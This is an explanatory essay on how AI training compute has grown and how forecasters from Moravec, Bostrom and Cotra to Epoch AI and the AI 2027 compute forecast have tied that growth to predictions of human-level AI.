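In 2024 Epoch AI put the growth of training compute at a factor of four to five a year. Compute for notable models had grown 4.1 times a year since 2010, with a 90 per cent interval of 3.7 to 4.6. For models among the ten largest at their release, growth was faster at first but slowed to 4.2 times a year after about 2018. Epoch AI's current figure, from November 2026, is five times a year for the largest language models since 2020, or a doubling every 5.2 months. The 2024 analysis had already found growth of 5.0 times a year for the same kind of model, so growth has not accelerated.

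The largest training run with a published estimate is still Grok 4's. Elon Musk's xAI released the model in July 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that training it took 5 × 10^26 FLOP on 200,000 chips. That was 13 times the compute and 12 times the chips used for Llama 3.1 a year earlier, so almost the whole increase came from a bigger cluster. If growth continued at five times a year, the largest run of November 2026 would use about eight times as much compute as Grok 4's. Whether anyone has trained such a model is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) acknowledges that there is little data on closed models after early 2025, so the fivefold rate is well supported up to then and much less so for 2026.

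The evidence on the supply of chips is better, and it shows that growth has slowed. Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You of Epoch AI found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, compared with roughly six times in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant and could be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Training runs have been able to grow faster than the supply because the leading laboratories used only part of it. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had perhaps 10 to 15 per cent of the computing power of the world's working AI chips, and the five largest developers together probably had less than half.

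AI companies also have to divide their computing power between training and inference, the running of finished models for users. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024 and $1.8 billion on inference, but by 2025 the two used roughly equal shares of its computing power. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for text from AI models seemed to be growing about tenfold a year, and supply three- to fourfold.

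Reinforcement learning makes the boundary between training and inference less clear. The model makes many attempts at a problem, which is itself inference, and the training program reinforces the attempts that score well. Producing the attempts keeps chips less busy than ordinary training does, so Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume a lower utilisation for reinforcement learning. As laboratories do more of it, the same chips running for the same time will perform fewer operations, so training compute will understate the growth in the resources a run uses.

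### Laboratories and universities

AI chip stocks can be measured in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same total speed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and about 1.7 million at the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.25 to 2.2 million for the later figure. Google DeepMind had about 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1.0 million and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) 0.6 million.

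Figures for training compute leave out most of the computing power that these companies devote to research. Of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research and training in 2024, Denain and Wu attribute only 9.6 per cent to the final runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and models that OpenAI did not release. The share for final runs was 12.3 per cent at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at its competitor MiniMax. These are shares of spending, and experiments probably use their chips less efficiently, so the shares of actual operations may be less lopsided. The figures still support Moravec's side of his argument with McCarthy, because OpenAI has used several times as much computing to find a good program as it used for the final training of the models it released.

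A typical academic has about four GPUs. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024 and found that most could use four at a time for a few days. Ten per cent had access to H100s, 85 per cent had no budget for renting computers, and 41 per cent could not link several machines for one run. The sample was small and recruited partly through social media, but a larger study found similar numbers. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined papers on large, general-purpose models from 2022 to 2024 and surveyed 229 of their first authors. Accepted papers used a median of four GPUs, and the usual range of one to eight stayed steady over the three years.

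Four of Nvidia's A100 chips, a common type in universities, have a combined peak speed of about 1.25 H100s. If OpenAI used half of its 1.7 million H100-equivalents for research and shared them equally among a thousand researchers, each would have about 870, or some 700 times as much as an academic with four A100s. OpenAI does not share them equally, and its researchers also have to compete for chips. Its president, Greg Brockman, has described allocating them as "pain and suffering", according to Fortune (2026).

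Moravec's dilution still affects researchers outside the companies, but it no longer cancels the gains in hardware. More researchers now want GPUs. Papers on large general-purpose models rose from 2 to 35 per cent of those accepted at the eight conferences that Hao and colleagues studied, while the number of chips per project did not grow. But four A100s are about 400 times as fast as the two chips that trained AlexNet, so a typical academic's machine speed has doubled roughly every 16 months since 2012. University researchers are nevertheless falling behind the companies. Khandelwal and colleagues calculated that four A100s could train Pythia-1B, a small language model, in 18 days. Training Llama 3.1 405B on the same chips would take more than 950 years, even at full speed.

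Some universities have much more computing power than others. Stanford HAI noted that Harvard bought 384 H100s and Princeton 300, though Meta announced an order for 350,000 in the same week that Princeton announced its purchase. *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023), which covered both companies and universities, reports that 62 per cent of respondents had fewer than eight GPUs, while 15 people with more than 100 each had 86 per cent of the total. Shared national facilities only partly correct this inequality. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that researchers at the top tier of American research universities used about three quarters of the computing time on such facilities from 2014 to 2023. It also cites Epoch AI's finding that none of the notable models of 2024 came from a university, whereas AlexNet came from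 one in 2012.

It is less clear how much the shortage holds academics back. In the survey by Khandelwal and colleagues, 66 per cent rated their satisfaction with their institution's computers at three out of five or lower. But when CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, asked more than four hundred AI researchers what limited their work, they named talent more often than computing power when explaining their choice of projects. Academics and industry researchers gave similar answers. These answers may partly reflect how researchers choose their problems, as Hanson observed of an earlier generation. Someone with four GPUs seldom plans a project that needs four thousand, and so may not report computing power as the obstacle.

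## How the two views shaped forecasts

Moravec described the thirty years at 1 MIPS to defend a forecast. Many AI researchers in the 1990s thought that fully intelligent machines were centuries away, because half a century of work had barely matched an insect. Moravec answered that for most of that time researchers had only an insect's worth of computing power, so their slow start was poor evidence about later progress.

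The inference is sound, but it only removes a reason for pessimism. If no program could have succeeded at 1 MIPS, the failures of those decades don't show how hard the right program is to find. To predict when human-level AI would arrive, Moravec had to estimate how much computing power it needs and when researchers could afford it.

### A speed for the brain

Moravec started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because engineers had written programs that do a similar job. The retina detects edges and movements at about a million points, ten times a second, and a robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume. This gives

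retina: 1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 1,000 MIPS

brain: 1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second

He checked the result against computer chess. Deep Blue's 3 million MIPS were a thirtieth of his figure for the brain, and he found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. The check is weak because nobody had measured that fraction, and a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

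Sandberg doubted that the flat, highly optimised retina could represent the densely connected cortex. He also compared their neuron counts, about 10^8 in the retina and 10^11 to 10^12 in the whole brain. The brain's count is only 1,000 to 10,000 times larger, which would make Moravec's estimate 10 to 100 times too high. (Sandberg wrote "too small", apparently a slip.) But his own rough count of the signals passing between groups of neurons came to 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure.

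Moravec replied that evolution can build two small neurons as easily as one twice the size, so it should maximise computation per unit of volume, not per neuron. He granted that extrapolating from the retina might overestimate or underestimate the brain's computing power. Evolution may have packed the retina unusually tightly because vision is so important, but the retina must also be transparent, which may have ruled out better designs. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000) he called the step from retina to brain "a risky extrapolation".

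If computing power per dollar doubles every 12 to 18 months, as Moravec believed, a hundredfold error moves the forecast date by only seven to ten years.

### Moravec's dates, and who would pay

Moravec recalled in 2004 how his expectations had changed:

| Date of forecast | Operations per second | Machine | Expected arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | A million linked chips, built by an Apollo-scale project for a few billion dollars | In about ten years |
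| Late 1970s | 10^12 | A supercomputer, given the effort that weapons laboratories received | In about 20 years |
| Mid-1980s | 10^13 | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| Late 1990s | 10^14 | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

His estimate of the necessary speed rose a hundredfold, which takes fewer than seven doublings to make up. The price he expected anyone to pay fell from billions of dollars to a thousand, which takes more than twenty doublings. His dates moved later mainly because he stopped expecting large budgets.

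In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would reach 10^13 operations per second before 2010, and Virginia Tech built one that fast in 2004 for about $6 million. But he headed the relevant section "Human equivalence in 40 years", which would be 2028. Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a critique of forecasts based on the brain, is unfair to him when it has an imaginary Moravec predict human-level AI for about 2010.

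David Villa, another reader of the 1998 paper, asked why anyone should wait for cheap machines. The fastest supercomputers cost about $20 million and were within a factor of a hundred of Moravec's figure. Villa thought it was worth spending that much just to prove that human-level AI was possible. He suggested that $30 or $40 million might buy a machine that surpassed people and could then help build better ones.

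Moravec expected a crash project to cost "in the hundreds of millions of dollars at least", and he knew of nobody who believed the investment would pay off. Computing speed increases only in proportion to spending, but the speed available for the same money grows exponentially over time. He preferred "hacking patiently towards AI around 2020" to campaigning for a project that might save a few years.

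This was reasonable on his assumptions, since ten times the budget saves little more than three years if speed per dollar doubles annually. At the recent growth rate of 1.49-fold a year, it saves almost six. Companies have spent far more than Moravec thought anyone would. The chips that trained Llama 3.1 cost about $410 million, and *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) reports that Microsoft alone spent $32 billion on AI servers in 2024. Moravec had not ruled this out. He told Hanson that "Microsoft or someone else" might greatly increase its researchers' computing power, and he told Villa that commercial investment could dwarf any government programme. But he expected the money to go to household robots, and it went to language models instead.

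### From running a mind to training one

The philosopher Nick Bostrom adopted Moravec's history and his estimate in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). He quoted the account of AI stuck at 1 MIPS and concluded that the cause of its past failure would soon be gone. He used Moravec's 10^14 operations per second as a lower bound. His upper bound, about 10^17, assumed that a computer must simulate every neuron separately.

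Bostrom started from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, at 1.5 × 10^12, and assumed a doubling every 12 or 18 months. He forecast that the best machines would pass the lower bound between 2004 and 2008 and the upper bound between 2015 and 2024. Both forecasts came true, as IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 by October 2005 and Japan's Fugaku 4.4 × 10^17 by June 2021.

Bostrom's forecast about software was less accurate. He guessed that neuroscientists would understand the brain's learning methods well enough to copy them by about 2012. He also thought that back-propagation scaled badly beyond a few thousand neurons, but developers now use it to train the largest language models. He had meant only to set out the case for superintelligence by 2033, and in 2008 he added that he thought it less than 50 per cent likely. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and writer who also based forecasts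 on the growth of computing, republished *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* on his website in 2001.

Moravec and Bostrom asked when a computer would be fast enough to run a mind, while Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, asked when a developer could afford to train one. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra 2020) combined Moravec's kind of estimate with OpenAI's. "TAI" is transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution's.

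Cotra put the brain at about 10^15 FLOP/s, and assumed that a transformative model would need ten times as much because engineers' designs may be less efficient than evolution's. In simplified form, her calculation is then

training compute = FLOP per second of experience × seconds per trial × number of trials

A trial lasts as long as the model must act before it gets useful feedback. The number of trials depends on the size of the model, which she put at about 3 × 10^14 weights. Her median estimates ranged from about 10^31 FLOP if a trial lasts seconds to about 10^38 FLOP if it lasts years. A machine running at Moravec's figure would take about three billion years to perform 10^31 operations.

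Moravec recognized that training a program takes more computing power than running it. He imagined that robot manufacturers would train programs on factory supercomputers, each with perhaps 1,000 times the power of a robot's own computer, and then copy the programs into each robot. Even if the robot's computer ran at 10^14 operations per second, such a supercomputer would perform only about 3 × 10^24 operations in a year, and training Grok 4 took roughly 160 times that many.

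Cotra assumed that the largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, that spending would then double every two years, and that the price of computing would halve every two and a half years. She also assumed that every two to three years, better algorithms would halve the computation needed. Her report gave transformative AI a 10 per cent chance by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*.

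Others expected far less spending. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares Cotra's assumptions with the results of a 2022 forecasting tournament, in which the median forecast for the cost of the most expensive training run by 2024 was $35 million. According to Dean, GPT-4 had already cost about $100 million to train in 2022.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review, finds that Cotra was close on spending and prices but badly wrong on algorithms. She expected them to become 1.3 times as efficient each year, but the later estimate is 3.0 times. She relied mainly on a study of how much computing power programs needed to match AlexNet, then assumed slower progress on harder tasks, where progress turned out to be faster. "Effective" compute, which also includes growth in computing power, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. At the higher rate,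 an increase of twelve orders of magnitude takes about 12 years instead of 22, so this error alone can account for most of the difference between Cotra's forecast of 2052 and the earlier dates now common.

### Extending the trend in training compute

OpenAI's doubling time of 3.4 months allowed a different kind of forecast that needs no estimate of the brain's computing power. In their own *AI and Compute* (2022), Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of CSET asked how long anyone could pay for such growth. They priced one petaflop/s-day at about $450 on Google's chips. By the end of 2021, a training run that kept up with the trend would have needed just over a million petaflop/s-days and cost more than $450 million. By June 2026, a single run would cost more than the gross domestic product of the United States. If computing per dollar doubled every two years, that date would move only to May 2027.

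The supply of chips would run out even sooner. Lohn and Musser estimated generously that 35 million AI chips entered data centres each year. By December 2025, a single training run that kept to the trend would have needed every such chip in the world for three years. They concluded that the trend would break within two or three years, if it had not already. Progress would then depend more on better algorithms and specialised applications than on large increases in computation.

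Lohn and Musser were right about the trend, which Lyzhov had already found to be broken, but they underestimated the growth that would follow. Training compute went on growing four- to fivefold a year. They described a model with 100 trillion weights that would occupy 83,000 GPUs for a year and cost over $2 billion to train, a price they thought a nation-state could afford. At the chip speed they assumed, training it would take about 4.3 × 10^26 FLOP. A private company used slightly more compute to train Grok 4 three and a half years after their paper.

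In its 2022 projection, Epoch AI assumed that training compute would keep doubling about every six months for a while, then gradually return to the older doubling time of about 20 months. It gave a 75 per cent weight to the possibility that the fast growth could last about eight more years, 20 per cent to twelve years and 5 per cent to eighteen. On the central path, the largest run would use 10^28.7 FLOP in 2030 and 10^32.4 in 2040, and would pass Cotra's median requirement, about 10^34.4, around August 2046. The 95 per cent interval for that date was 2039 to 2060.

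Epoch AI called these figures projections, not predictions, and left out algorithmic progress. It therefore held Cotra's requirement fixed for 24 years, so 2046 is much too late as a forecast of capability if algorithms keep improving. The compute projections were also too low at first. The central figure for 2025 was about 8 × 10^25 FLOP, with an upper limit of 1.4 × 10^26, but Grok 4 used about six times the central figure and well over three times the upper limit.

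Dean's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, starts from the supply of chips. He expected chips to become 1.35 times as efficient each year and production to grow 1.65-fold, limited mainly by advanced packaging and fast memory. Together, these would increase total computing power about 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 18 million at the end of that year, 40 million at the end of 2026 and 100 million a year later. He also expected the leading company's share to rise, so that its computing power would grow 3.4-fold a year.

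The supply forecast has been fairly accurate so far. Dean predicted that in the second half of 2025 and early 2026 the leading company would have 9 per cent of the world's 18 million H100-equivalents, or 1.6 million. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million at the end of 2025. If that was 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working chips, the total was 11 to 17 million, somewhat below Dean's 18 million. He also expected the leading company to reach annualized revenue of $50 billion by the end of 2026, and Fortune reported in December that OpenAI had reached about that amount.

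The training runs in the scenario are harder to check. Dean projected a run of 10^27 FLOP ending in May 2025, one of 4 × 10^27 ending in February 2026, and one of 2 × 10^28 ending in March 2027. The largest run with a published estimate, Grok 4's, is half the size of the first. If the largest runs have grown fivefold a year since Grok 4, they reached about 4 × 10^27 in November 2026, about nine months later than Dean expected. The scenario also has AI surpassing the best human programmers in early 2027 and becoming superintelligent by the end of that year. Accurate forecasts of chips and revenue are little evidence for those dates, because Dean derived the dates from separate assumptions about how much AI would speed up its own development.

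### Moravec's machine in 2026

Moravec expected home computers to reach 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second, before 2030. If one FLOP counts as one instruction, a single chip passed that speed some years ago. Lohn and Musser cite an experiment in which Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, sustained 1.63 × 10^14 FLOP/s. The H100 has a peak of about 10^15 FLOP/s, so at $25,000 per chip, Moravec's speed costs $2,500. Dean projected a total cost of $20,000 per H100-equivalent in 2026, or $2,000 for Moravec's speed. American prices have roughly doubled since 1998, so $2,000 is close to $1,000 in 1998 dollars.

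The comparison overstates the chip's power, since the H100 reaches its peak only on large blocks of low-precision arithmetic, whereas Moravec had a general-purpose computer in mind. Even so, his forecast, made almost thirty years ahead, was right to within a small factor. His forecast for memory was much less accurate. He assumed that computers would continue to have about one megabyte of memory per MIPS, and that a computer equivalent to the brain would need 100 million megabytes. An H100 has about 90,000, less than a thousandth of that.

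His robot forecasts show the gap between computing speed and ability most clearly. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* he expected the first "universal robots" by about 2010. They would be human-sized, run at 5,000 MIPS, and could be programmed to do almost any simple chore. High-end personal computers already ran at about 1,000 MIPS in 2000. Even if their speed had doubled only every two years, they would have reached 32,000 MIPS by 2010, about six times what he thought the robots needed. Computers were fast enough by his own standard, but nobody had built the robots by then.

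AI has advanced much faster in work that people do at a computer. By December 2026, AI models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Moravec had compared human abilities to a landscape being flooded by rising computer power, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. He expected the flood to cover the peaks by about 2048. According to Astral Codex Ten, current forecasts of human-level AI range from the late 2020s to the 2040s, so his date for the whole range of abilities no longer looks early, though it can't be checked yet.

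### Algorithms and data

Wlodzislaw Duch, a Polish researcher who worked on neural networks, objected in 1998 that machines needed the right structure as well as speed. He pointed out that Japan's Fifth Generation project had promised machines that would perform enormous numbers of logical inferences per second, and that little had come of it. Moravec answered that scale mattered more than most AI researchers thought. He estimated that computers fell short of the human brain by a factor of a hundred million, whereas a human brain is only about 1,000 times as big as a mouse's.

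According to Astral Codex Ten's review, computing power for training grew 3.6-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms therefore contributed roughly 46 per cent of the growth in effective compute. The split depends heavily on the task. Lohn and Musser note that matching AlexNet's performance took only a twenty-fifth as much computation in 2018 as in 2012, while the compute used in the largest runs rose 300,000-fold. Both comparisons suggest that computing power is a major factor in progress, but not the only one.

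The two contributions are also hard to separate, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, as Moravec argued in the 1970s. Faster machines therefore helped produce some of the progress that these figures credit to algorithms.

Yudkowsky went further in his objection to Cotra, expecting researchers to find a new approach well before 2050 that would make calculations based on the brain irrelevant. According to Astral Codex Ten, this has not yet happened, and progress has come from larger training runs and steady refinement of known methods. Yudkowsky was still right that Cotra's dates were too late.

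Differences in available data may explain why language models advanced so much faster than robots. People had written an enormous amount of text that developers could train on, but there was no comparable record of how to handle objects in a cluttered kitchen. Computing power can partly make up for missing data by generating artificial training examples, and Dean assumed that the leading company would use about a fifth of its computing for this. The method works best where a program can easily check the results, as in mathematics or software, and less well where someone has to test them on a real robot.
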